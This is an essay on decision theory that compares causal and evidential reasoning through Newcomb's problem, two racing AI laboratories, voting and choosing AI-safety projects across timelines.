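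Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) note in *Causal Inference for All* that always-survivors are often healthier than other patients, and that advice based on them could expose everyone else to a useless or harmful treatment. They propose measuring, for the whole population, the effect on quality of life during the time a patient would be alive under either option and, separately, the quality of life during any extra time that one option provides. For a patient who would live six months untreated and a year with treatment, they would compare the first six months under each option and describe the second six on their own. This gives a doctor much better information, but someone still has to decide how much the extra months are worth.

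Xiang and colleagues try to avoid putting a number on death by ranking it below every other outcome and comparing the median patient under each treatment. They call this "always safe", which is too strong. A treatment that kills 49 of 100 patients and leaves 51 in excellent health has a better median than one that leaves all 100 in good health.

Researchers can also set the number without noticing. Economists often take logarithms of earnings to express effects as percentages, and because zero has no logarithm, they add 1 first. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that the choice of units then determines how much a move from zero counts. When someone's earnings rise from zero to $100, the logarithm rises by 4.6 if earnings are measured in dollars and by 9.2 if they are measured in cents. Going from $100 to $200 adds about 0.69 either way. Chen and Roth replicated papers from a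 leading economics journal that used a similar formula, and in half of them, multiplying the units by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%.

Rubin would rather not score death, because people differ in how they rate it. He suggests that a weak 90-year-old might prefer a score of 600 to death, while an Olympic athlete might prefer death to a sedentary and deteriorating life. Patients can still work out how much their own rating of death matters to the choice. If 50% of untreated patients survive, with an average quality of life of 8, and 80% of treated patients survive, with an average of 7, going untreated is better only for someone who rates death above about 5.3 out of 10.

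## Choosing between causal and evidential probabilities

People with a fever who call a doctor may die more often than those who do not, because the sickest are the most likely to call. Calling still lowers each patient's chance of dying. So "the act changes the probability of a state" can mean that the act influences the state, as treatment influences recovery, or that it is evidence about the state, as calling a doctor is evidence of a bad fever. The P(S | A) in Jeffrey's formula combines the two.

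Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, describes the difference as one between learning that you have done something and bringing it about. Learning that you own a Rolex gives you good evidence that you are rich, since mostly rich people buy them, but buying one makes you poorer.

Evidential decision theory judges acts by the outcomes expected given that they are done, so it uses P(S | A) without adjustment. Causal decision theory judges acts by what they would bring about, so it counts only the act's influence on the state. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains the difference in statistical terms. Evidential theory compares people who did A with people who did B, while causal theory compares what would happen if someone intervened to set the act to A or to B, leaving its causes unchanged. The severity of the fever is a confounder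 because it affects both who calls the doctor and who dies.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted you would take that box alone.

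| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates. But Schmidtz and Wright suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make. Jeffrey's formula then gives

EU(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

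EU(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

The student's dominance argument failed because studying helps a student pass, whereas in Newcomb's problem nothing you do now can change whether the money is in the box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

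With these prizes, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for Jeffrey's formula to favour taking one box. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes experiments in which a predictor could reach this accuracy with current technology by using statistical patterns in people's choices. Neal thinks that once people can see how such a predictor works, they will agree that they should take both boxes.

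### How causal decision theory assigns the probabilities

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. Their theory therefore replaces P(C | A) with the probability of the counterfactual "If I were to do A, then C would happen". In Newcomb's problem, if p is the probability that the million is already in the box, then p is also the probability of "If I took one box, the million would be there" and of "If I took both, the million would be there". Taking one box therefore has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value $1,000 higher, whatever p is.

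This version can give the wrong answer when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines someone charging $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if you took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so both have a probability of zero. This version therefore assigns the bet a value of zero and wrongly permits you to take it.

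The philosopher David Lewis avoided this by using what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things you care about do and do not depend on what you do now, and it can state chances as well as certainties. Writing K for a dependency hypothesis, his formula is

EU(A) = P(K₁) × u(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × u(A, K₂) + …

This is Savage's formula with dependency hypotheses as the columns. These hypotheses are independent of the act because you cannot now influence how things depend on what you do. Gallow proves that Lewis's formula and Gibbard and Harper's agree whenever it is settled what each act would lead to. The column headed "War only if we disarm" in the nuclear example was a simple dependency hypothesis. Including chances in the hypotheses makes them more realistic, since hardly anyone arguing about a catastrophe claims that one policy would certainly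 cause it and another would certainly prevent it.

### Where the two theories agree

The fast and slow plans show how this works. Their safe branches were worth 100 and 90, the catastrophe was worth 0, and their chances of safety were 0.80 and 0.90. Those chances could come from uncertainty between two dependency hypotheses, each with a probability of one half:

| Chance of the safe branch | If speed adds danger | If speed adds no danger |
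|---|---|---|
| Fast plan | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Slow plan | 0.90 | 0.90 |

By Lewis's formula, the fast plan scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80, and the slow plan scores 81 in both columns. Jeffrey's formula gives the same scores as long as the choice of plan is not evidence about whether speed adds danger. Both formulas include the branch-probability term of −9 and favor the slow plan, whereas the conditional comparison leaves that term out and favors the fast plan.

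So causal decision theory can't be used to justify that comparison. Its supporters accept some dominance arguments that evidential theorists reject, but only when the person deciding can't influence which state holds. A catastrophe that the act would help to cause doesn't meet that condition. Lewis wrote that a theory which ignores causes "will do when the causal relations are right for it", and he thought they very often are. The two theories can disagree only where an act is evidence about a state that it does not influence.

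### Two laboratories that reason alike

Suppose two AI laboratories hire from the same universities, read the same research and answer to similar investors. Each has to decide whether to race before it can find out what the other has decided. The payoffs to the first laboratory are:

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 65 | 100 |
| Hold back | 60 | 95 |

The first laboratory gains 35 points if its rival holds back, whatever the laboratory itself does, and 5 points if it races, whatever the rival does. Racing therefore dominates. These payoffs already include the danger caused by the laboratory's own racing. If the laboratory had left that danger out, it would be making the conditional comparison again. If the danger were 6 points greater, holding back would dominate and the two theories would agree.

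Now suppose that, because they think alike, the laboratories make the same choice 90% of the time. The evidential scores are

EU(race) = 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 100 = 68.5

EU(hold back) = 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5

Evidential decision theory recommends holding back, and would do so at any rate of agreement above about 57%. Causal decision theory uses the same probability q that the rival holds back when evaluating either act. Racing then scores 65 + 35q and holding back scores 60 + 35q, so racing is better by 5 however similar the laboratories are.

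One formula covers both answers. Holding back changes the score by

35 × (increase in the probability that the rival holds back) − 5

In the evidential version, the increase is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which gives a gain of 23. The causal version counts only influence, so if neither laboratory can see what the other is doing, the increase is zero and holding back loses 5. If the rival would respond to restraint, the causal increase is also positive, and an increase of more than one seventh, or about 14 percentage points, would make holding back the better act under both theories. Whether real rivals respond to restraint is a factual question that can't be settled by showing that they resemble each other.

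AI systems give both kinds of answer in games like this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told language models how similar the other player was to them. At 80% similarity, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes cooperated, reasoning that cooperating had an expected payoff of 1.6 and defecting 1.4. At other times it defected, reasoning that defecting was dominant for both players. It could defect for the same reason even at 100% similarity.

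The figure for similarity also needs a definition. Those payoffs fit a game in which a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating alone. If "60% similar" means that the players' choices match 60% of the time, cooperating scores 1.2 and defecting scores 1.8. If it means that the other player copies your decision 60% of the time and otherwise decides independently, cooperating scores 0.2 more than defecting. One model in the study used this second meaning. Someone who says that two laboratories are "90% correlated" should say which meaning they intend, though with the payoffs above the evidential recommendation would be the same either way.

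### The case for the causal answer

In Nozick's best example, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu, but not Tom, died of a hereditary disease that is genetically linked to a liking for academic work. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but he reasons that if he goes into athletics he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to get the disease. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, because Joe's choice can't affect who his father is.

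Schmidtz and Wright make the same point about the boxes. They imagine you walking out the door with the opaque box under your arm, still closed, when someone runs up and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Surely you should take it, and taking both boxes amounts to the same thing.

The standard objection to using causal probabilities is that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that those people were offered more. In the laboratory example, a laboratory that races can expect 68.5, but could have expected only 63.5 if it had held back against the same rival. A laboratory that holds back can expect 91.5, but could have expected 96.5 by racing. The second laboratory can expect more than the first because its rival is probably holding back too, although its own restraint reduced its expected score by 5 points.

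Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that his formula could pick the wrong act. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that Jeffrey responded by requiring a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that the act still looks best on the assumption that you have decided on it. Holding back fails this test because once the laboratory has decided to hold back, it expects its rival to do the same, and racing would then be worth 5 more. Racing passes because a laboratory that has decided to race expects its rival to race, and still does better by racing.

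A causal decision theorist can also do something about being poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise in which a rational person who expects to meet the predictor prepares by becoming the sort of person who takes one box. This preparation is rational by causal standards because it happens before the forecast and influences it, even if taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Before its rival decides, a laboratory could likewise publicly bind itself to hold back. If the rival takes notice, the commitment causally influences the rival's decision, and the laboratory no longer has to rely on its resemblance to the rival.

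### The case for the evidential answer

Supporters of evidential theory can make the two agents more alike until the causal answer looks absurd. In one such case, two copies of a program run in separate rooms with exactly the same inputs. Each cares only about its own money, and each can either send the other $1 million or keep $1,000 for itself. Unless a computer malfunctions, they will do the same thing. Under causal theory, each copy should keep the $1,000, since neither can influence the other, so both finish with $1,000 when they could have had $1 million.

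On this view, each copy "controls" what the other does without causing it, and this kind of control is what matters to a decision. The causal calculation also uses expectations that nobody should have. If a copy starts out 99% sure that the other will keep the money, causal theory values sending at $10,000 and keeping at $11,000. But a copy that sends the million knows that the other is sending one too, so it should expect $1 million. It is odd to compare two acts using a value for one of them that you know will be wrong if you choose it.

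*Two-boxing is irrational* disputes the counterfactuals that causal theorists rely on. Someone who trusts the predictor and has not yet decided has good reason to say "If I were to take both boxes, I would get only $1,000" and none to say "I would get $1,001,000". On this ordinary use of "would", considering what would happen favours taking one box. Causal theorists can reply that they mean "would" in a stricter sense, which holds fixed everything the act can't influence. Skyrms explicitly stipulated this because he thought ordinary counterfactuals were too ambiguous. The stricter reading is coherent, but evidential theorists reject it as a guide to choice, so causal theorists can't argue against them by assuming it.

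Neal tries to show that someone who follows causal theory can still have reason to take one box and get the million dollars. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, and that a good enough simulation would be conscious and unable to tell that it was a simulation. Suppose you think there is an even chance that you are the simulation, and you care about the money the real person takes home. Choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million if you are the simulation, and costs you $1,000 if you are the real person. On purely causal grounds, choosing one box is therefore better by $499,500 on average.

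This doesn't help with the two programs, because neither is a simulation that decides what the other will receive. It also doesn't help if the simulated person doesn't care about the real one. Neal accepts the causal answer that players should not cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the general form of the laboratories' problem. He adds that the usual assumptions leave out most people's motives. A laboratory whose leaders care about everyone a catastrophe would kill may not have the payoffs in the table.

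The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga raise a more technical challenge about the laws of nature. Suppose you are very confident in a theory, D, on which the past and the laws settle everything you do, and consider two bets. In the first, you win by raising your hand if D is true and by keeping it down if D is false. It seems you should raise it. In the second, you get a million if H is true, whatever you do, plus a thousand for keeping your hand down. H is the proposition that the distant past was such that, according to D, you will raise your hand now. Causal theorists say you should keep it down, since you can't influence the past. But if D and H are both true, you can't keep your hand down. Elga proved that no single way of supposing an act supports both answers while giving such impossible combinations a probability of zero.

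Fusco replies that the proof assumes you bring the same probabilities to both bets. Learning the prizes tells you something about what you will do, and therefore about what D predicts, so your probabilities may differ between the two bets by the time you choose. This makes the causal answers consistent, but it probably will not persuade anyone who already found the second one implausible. Sjölander complains that writers on both sides claim their theory gets such cases right without first defining what it means for a theory to perform well.

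The example of the two programs is a strong argument against causal decision theory, but the argument is much weaker for the laboratories. The programs would make the same choice whatever their reason for it. Two laboratories might match when both follow the usual commercial reasoning, but stop matching if only one starts thinking about correlation. The 90% figure therefore has to hold for a laboratory that considers correlation when it decides.

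Evidential theorists also have an answer about Joe. The gene is supposed to affect his career through his tastes, and he already knows that he likes academic work. Once he has taken that into account, choosing athletics gives him no further evidence about his father. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the idea that a person can feel the inclination that his choice would otherwise reveal. If it works, Joe can follow evidential theory and still become an academic.

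But the same defence weakens the evidential case for restraint. A laboratory can infer a good deal about a similar rival from what it knows of its own finances, staff and leanings, and the 90% chance of agreement has to hold after it has taken all this into account. In Newcomb's problem, Neal requires that nothing participants know about themselves, including an early inclination towards one box, affects their confidence that the predictor is right. An agreement rate estimated by observing laboratories from outside is unlikely to meet that condition.

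### Choosing an act because it would be good news

Lewis complained that evidential theory recommends "managing the news", or acting so as to get good news about things you cannot control. In arguments about catastrophe, this leads people to act as if a mere correlation were an influence, which is the reverse of the mistake in the conditional comparison, where they ignore an influence that exists.

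Suppose that, in the example of the fast and slow plans, laboratories usually choose the fast plan when their systems have proved easy to control. An outsider who hears that a laboratory has chosen it might reasonably raise the probability that speed adds no danger from 50% to 80%. Given the fast plan, the chance of the safe branch is then 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.86, so the fast plan scores 86. The slow plan still scores 81, since its chance of safety is 0.90 whether or not speed adds danger. A laboratory that put the outsider's figures into Jeffrey's formula would choose the fast plan because that choice would be evidence that speed adds no danger. But the choice would not make speed less dangerous, so the causal scores are still 80 for the fast plan and 81 for the slow plan.

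A careful evidential theorist would reject this argument as well. The outsider learns something from the choice because it reflects test results that the laboratory has seen and the outsider hasn't. If those results justify being 80% confident that speed adds no danger, the laboratory should use that figure before choosing, and then causal theory also favours the fast plan, by 86 to 81. If the laboratory has no such results, it lacks the evidence that made other laboratories' choices informative. In either case, the decision to go fast provides no further reason for going fast. The theories would disagree only if the choice were still informative after the laboratory had taken into account everything it knew about itself.

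People can manage the news in favour of caution too. A government might set up a small safety institute because countries with such institutes tend to be well prepared. If the preparation comes from other things those countries do, the institute will make the government feel better without making anyone safer. (Appeals to what one's counterfactual selves would choose, which come up in bets on easy alignment, are a separate matter.)

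Some news is relevant to a choice, however. In *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, Gallow distinguishes news that the world is good from news that the act can make it better, and argues that the first is no reason to perform the act. Suppose that choosing the slow plan were a sign that speed is dangerous. This would be bad news about the world, but it would also be news that slowing down does some good. A laboratory that rejected the slow plan to avoid the bad news would be rejecting it exactly when it was most useful.

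### When the causal structure is unknown

Philosophers can stipulate that the choice in Newcomb's problem has no influence on the boxes' contents, but people facing real decisions often know only that an act and a state are correlated. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, but only one if they couldn't rule out an influence. They imagine the opaque box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium, with someone thumping underneath and a predictor who is also a magician. The box might be standing on a trapdoor. If it became transparent, they would take both.

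A causal decision theorist can calculate whether to take one box by considering the chance that the 90% accuracy comes from your choice somehow influencing the contents. If it does, taking one box is better by $799,000, and if it doesn't, taking one box is worse by $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better when the probability of such influence is above one in 800, and the thumping alone might justify that much suspicion.

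For the two laboratories, holding back gains 23 points if the correlation is entirely due to influence and loses 5 if none of it is. A laboratory that accepts causal decision theory should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that the correlation is entirely due to influence is more than 5/28, or about 18%. To estimate that chance, it would need to know whether its rival could detect restraint in time and would then have any reason to act differently. Evidence that the two companies share a culture would be irrelevant to this estimate.

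A record of past agreement may not help either. Schmidtz and Wright describe a predictor who has no million dollars and never puts anything in the box. His assistant explains this to everyone, so everyone sensibly takes both boxes and the predictor is never wrong. His perfect record is no evidence of what he would have done for someone who took only one. Similarly, two laboratories that have always raced have made the same choice every time, but nobody has seen what either would do if the other held back.

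Schmidtz and Wright compare treating a correlation as a sign of influence, when the mechanism is hidden, to eating mushrooms, falling ill and blaming the mushrooms. The inference is invalid, but people who make it eat less poison, and they lose little as long as there is something else to eat. If the alternative to mushrooms were starvation, they would want better evidence before giving them up. Likewise, if racing were worth 20 points to the laboratory instead of 5, the laboratory would have to be about 71% confident that its restraint influenced the rival before restraint became the better choice.

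## When it is sound to set some possibilities aside

It is often sound to ignore a possible state. Someone choosing between two fire extinguishers at the same price can ignore the futures in which nothing catches fire, because neither extinguisher makes a fire more likely, and without a fire it makes no difference which one they bought. People who commit the fallacy instead ignore the bad futures and plan for the good ones.

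### The two conditions

Let N be the state someone wants to ignore. Suppose N has probability q_A under act A and q_B under act B, and that its outcomes have utilities u_A and u_B. Its contribution to the difference in expected utility splits into two parts, as the difference between the fast and slow plans did:

q_A × u_A − q_B × u_B = q_A × (u_A − u_B) + (q_A − q_B) × u_B

The first part is zero if the two outcomes are equally good, and the second is zero if N is equally likely under both acts. When both conditions hold, dropping N does not change the difference. The two parts could also cancel by coincidence, but only for one choice of zero on the utility scale. Adding k to every utility adds k × (q_A − q_B) to N's contribution, so the parts no longer cancel unless the probabilities are equal.

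After dropping N, people usually condition on the remaining states, which means scaling up their probabilities until they add up to one. If N has probability q under both acts, then

EU(A) − EU(B) = (1 − q) × [EU(A given not-N) − EU(B given not-N)]

Conditioning therefore can't change which act is better, but it exaggerates how much better it is. Suppose the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000 and the better extinguisher would prevent $20,000 more damage. A shopper who assumes there will be a fire would pay up to $20,000 extra for the better extinguisher, when it is worth only $20 extra. If the extinguishers differ in price, or if the shopper could buy neither, the choice also affects the outcome when there is no fire, so the shopper has to consider that possibility too.

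The condition on outcomes depends on how much the outcomes of different acts differ in a given state, so a terrible state can fail to meet it. Savage called an event null if all acts are equivalent given that event. Pawitan and Lee mention someone who doesn't care what happens to his wealth after he dies. He can ignore the possibility of dying soon when deciding whether to write a will. Dying would be at least as bad for a parent of young children, but the parent can't ignore the possibility, because the children will be better off if there is a will.

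Meeting one condition doesn't mean the other is met. The outcome for a patient who dies is the same whichever treatment he had, but one treatment may still make dying less likely.

When the conditions nearly hold, one can check whether the error matters. If a state has a 1% chance under every act, and the acts' outcomes in it differ by at most 5 units, ignoring it changes the comparison by at most 0.05, so an act that leads by 0.3 in the remaining states is still better.

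### Savage's sure-thing principle

This kind of narrowing applies Savage's sure-thing principle. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, use a version that fits it closely. If you would choose one act over another assuming some event happens, and both acts have the same payoff if it doesn't, you should choose the first act without knowing whether the event will happen. Savage thought no other principle outside logic was so readily accepted. But Zaffalon and Miranda (2021), in *The Sure Thing*, emphasise that it isn't a logical principle and can fail.

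Jeffrey showed how by changing Savage's story of the businessman who would buy a property whichever candidate won. In Jeffrey's version the election is for mayor, and buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, adds that the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. Say the property is worth 5 to him whoever wins, a Democratic mayor would cost him 100, and buying raises the Democrat's chances by ten percentage points. He gains 5 if he buys after the election, but buying before it also costs him 10 on average, which leaves him 5 worse off than not buying.

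Jeffrey concluded that the principle applies only when states are independent of acts. Pearl thinks this excludes too many cases, and requires only that states not depend causally on acts. An evidential decision theorist would keep Jeffrey's stricter requirement.

Without a requirement like this, an act can raise the average in every branch and still do harm. Pearl illustrates this with a joke, attributed to the comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, three safe ones worth 90, 90 and 20, and two catastrophes worth 0 each. An act that turns the weakest safe future into a catastrophe worth 10 makes one future worse and none better, yet it raises the safe average from about 67 to 90 and the catastrophe average from 0 to about 3.

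The economist Maurice Allais raised a different objection. *Decision Theory* presents it as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million, and also prefer D to C. Yet tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without those tickets, A is the same as C and B is the same as D. Savage first reacted as many people do, but later decided that he had made an error. Allais thought that both preferences were reasonable, and the philosopher Lara Buchak has since developed a theory of rational choice that permits them.

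Esponda and Vespa tested whether people make such choices because they don't think through the cases. People chose once in the usual way and once in a version that told them what they would get in the states where their choice made no difference and asked what they wanted in the others. Across five well-known problems, between about 20% and 70% of people gave different answers to the two versions. The second version roughly halved the rate of inconsistent choices in four of the problems, but not in Allais's, where about as many people became inconsistent as became consistent. Perhaps some of them value certainty, though this was the only problem with imaginary money. People who value certainty for its own sake can't rely on the two conditions, because what happens in an ignored state may determine whether an act is safe.

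### Voting as though the vote were decisive

Suppose someone has decided to vote and is choosing between two candidates. The other votes either already elect one of them or are tied. A secret ballot doesn't affect those other votes, and unless they are tied, the same candidate wins either way. Under these two conditions, the voter should set aside every possibility except the tie and choose as though the vote were decisive, however unlikely that is. This doesn't work for a voter who cares about the margin, perhaps because a strong result would help a small party next time, since the choice then makes a difference whether or not the other votes are tied.

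Deciding whether to vote at all is another matter, because voting takes time whether or not there is a tie. *Why vote?* (2005) gives the formula

U = p × B − C

where p is the chance of being decisive, B is the benefit of the better candidate winning, and C is the cost of voting. A voter who assumed a tie here would replace p with 1, and would conclude that almost any sacrifice was worthwhile to reach the polling station.

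In an American presidential election, p is tiny. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculate it by multiplying the chance that the voter's state is necessary for winning the electoral college by the chance that the state is tied, given that it is necessary. The average for 2008 was about 1 in 60 million, a figure that the philosopher Toby Ord cites in *Casting the Decisive Vote*. If the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the expected benefit of voting is far less than a cent when the voter counts only their own $100, and $500 when they count everyone's.

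Ord also derives a minimum for p in elections decided by a simple majority, assuming that the probability distribution over vote shares has a single peak. Suppose a million other people vote and the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. The underdog wins with any of half a million vote totals, so the average probability of these totals is 0.1/500,000, or 1 in 5 million. If the peak is on the favourite's side, the probabilities fall as the underdog's total rises above a tie, so a tie is at least as likely as that average. (If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same argument with the favourite's totals gives a higher minimum.) In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Ord infers that p can't be much lower than one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone conclusion. For someone who counts everyone's interests, voting is then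 worthwhile roughly when the better candidate's value to the average citizen exceeds the burden of voting.

### What a voter learns from being decisive

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. Nearly a million people who were already at the polls left the amendment question blank, although it was at the top of the ballot. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995) explains how abstaining can be rational even when voting takes no effort.

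In their example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that will be either expensive or cheap. Everyone wants the alternative if it is cheap and the status quo if it is expensive. At least one voter knows which it is, and the others think there is a 90% chance it is expensive. It seems obvious that the uninformed voters should support the status quo.

But suppose all the uninformed voters vote for the status quo. Then one uninformed voter's ballot can change the result only if someone else has voted for the alternative, and only informed voters who know the alternative is cheap would do that. So an uninformed voter whose ballot is decisive should vote for the alternative, even though they think it is probably the worse option. If all the uninformed voters reason this way and switch, the argument reverses and each of them should prefer the status quo.

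Uninformed voters can avoid the swing voter's curse by abstaining. If the other uninformed voters abstain, one more uninformed vote can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter and the vote goes against that voter. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment*, report an error in the original proof that uninformed voters who are indifferent between the candidates do better to abstain, and they supply a correct proof.

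It is still right to consider only the decisive state here, but it is a mistake to keep using the 90% after narrowing to that state. The uninformed voter has to compare the probability that their vote is decisive *and* the alternative is expensive with the probability that their vote is decisive *and* the alternative is cheap. When all the others support the status quo, the first probability is zero. Bidders for an oil lease have the same problem, because the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. A sensible bidder therefore bids less, after considering what must be true if the bid wins.

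People find this difficult even in a very simple election. Esponda and Vespa drew a ball from an urn with seven white balls and three black ones, and paid $5 if the majority of three votes matched its colour. Two of the voters were computers, which both voted white if the ball was white and split if it was black. The third voter was a person who couldn't see the ball, and whose vote could therefore change the result only when it was black. Voting black always wins the $5, and voting white wins it 70% of the time, but many people voted white. Telling people that their vote mattered in only one case didn't significantly reduce mistakes in the problems where the researchers tried it. More people chose correctly when they had to say how they would vote if that case had occurred.

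### Choosing work for the futures where it has most effect

Many people who work on the dangers of AI choose projects that would do most good if extremely powerful AI arrived within a few years, even if they expect it later. Suppose early arrival has a probability of 0.2, whichever project someone chooses. This table gives the number of percentage points by which each project would reduce the risk of catastrophe:

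| | Early arrival (0.2) | Late arrival (0.8) | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Project B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Someone who plans only for early arrival will choose A, which is six times as effective in that case, even though B is better overall. Late arrival can't be left out, even though it is equally likely under both projects, because B does some good in that case and A does none. A's expected advantage from early arrival is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points, which is less than B's expected advantage of 0.8 points from late arrival. A is the better project only if the probability of early arrival is above 2/7, or about 29%. If B also did no good after a late arrival, A would be better at any nonzero probability of early arrival, and planning only for early arrival would introduce no error.

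Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each scenario from "leverage", the expected impact of someone's work if that scenario happens. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People usually argue for concentrating on the earliest because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then, and because AI is more likely to take over, so there is more risk to reduce. But a later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who are already well informed probably have the most leverage in the early scenario, while funders, who need time to spend large sums well, should plan for something closer to 2035.

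Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. One of Forethought's authors estimates that this future would be 29% more valuable if the automation came by 2035 than by 2027, and the other estimates 54%. They put little weight on these figures and say they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day.

Anyone who plans for one scenario has to ask what else is likely to be true in it, as the uninformed voter does. If the automation comes by 2027, Forethought expects one of today's leading American companies to achieve it, with no binding international agreements on such AI in place. It thinks that by 2045 China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead. A plan mixes conditions from different scenarios if it assumes early arrival but depends on a new treaty, or assumes late arrival but depends on knowing the staff of today's companies.

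In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning over the whole range of dates when AI powerful enough to transform the world might arrive. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and his median date is 2038. He once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But a one in five chance of being too late leaves the book with 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

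That calculation is right for the book alone, but a quicker project may do good in the early futures, where the book does none. Suppose the quicker project would do m times as much good after an early arrival as after a late one. With Ord's probabilities, the book is the better choice if, after a late arrival, it does more than 1 + m/4 times as much good as the quicker project. That means the book has to be 25% better if m is 1, and twice as good if m is 4. Ord accepts that there is such a multiplier, because few people work on these problems now, and that it sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for both effects, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

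Ord wants governments and universities to do more to hedge against early arrival, by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He suspects that people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on early arrival. The best choice for one more person depends on what the others are doing, because the most useful projects for early arrival may already have enough people. Some work for late arrival also has to start before anyone knows whether AI will arrive early, because founding a research field or training a generation of students takes years.

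### Three warning signs

One warning sign is that people stop accounting for a scenario's probability once they condition on it. An appendix to Forethought's comparison advises people to "condition on 2027 timelines" if they could reduce takeover risk by 29% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. That threshold is correct only if the two scenarios are equally likely. If 2035 is twice as likely, the reduction in the 2027 scenario has to be about 2.6 times the reduction in the 2035 one. Forethought says elsewhere in the piece that a difference in likelihood could outweigh a difference in leverage, but someone who remembered only the 29% would choose badly.

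People also tend to overlook side effects in the states they have set aside. Ord warns that public statements suited to an early arrival could discredit the people who made them if AI takes longer. If project A raised the risk after a late arrival by half a point in this way, its expected reduction would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Side effects can also be good. Forethought points out that research aimed at early arrival builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems. If that lowered the risk after a late arrival by half a point, project A's expected reduction would rise to 1.0, more than project B's.

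The third sign is a state defined by how things turn out, such as "we survive" or "the project succeeds", rather than by something settled before the choice. People who "play to their outs" by assuming that alignment is easy at least avoid this mistake. The date when powerful AI arrives is less clear-cut. A single student choosing a thesis can treat it as settled, but a large laboratory or a government can't. Suppose project A built more capable AI to study it, and this raised the chance of early arrival from 0.2 to 0.25. If catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely after an early arrival than a late one, the project would reduce the risk by 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points and increase it by 0.05 × 20 = 1 point.

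## Judging the argument that a rival will build it anyway

Many Americans who want their country to race China to advanced AI accept that the technology is dangerous. They say China will build it whatever the United States does, so an American pause would give away the lead without removing the danger. This argument can be sound if China's conduct does not depend on the American choice.

### The case for racing

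*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but carefully sets out the case for it. According to that case, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive soon, and whoever controlled it first would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. A country's security would therefore depend on who gets there first. The case also rests on the premise that at least one rival is racing or soon will be.

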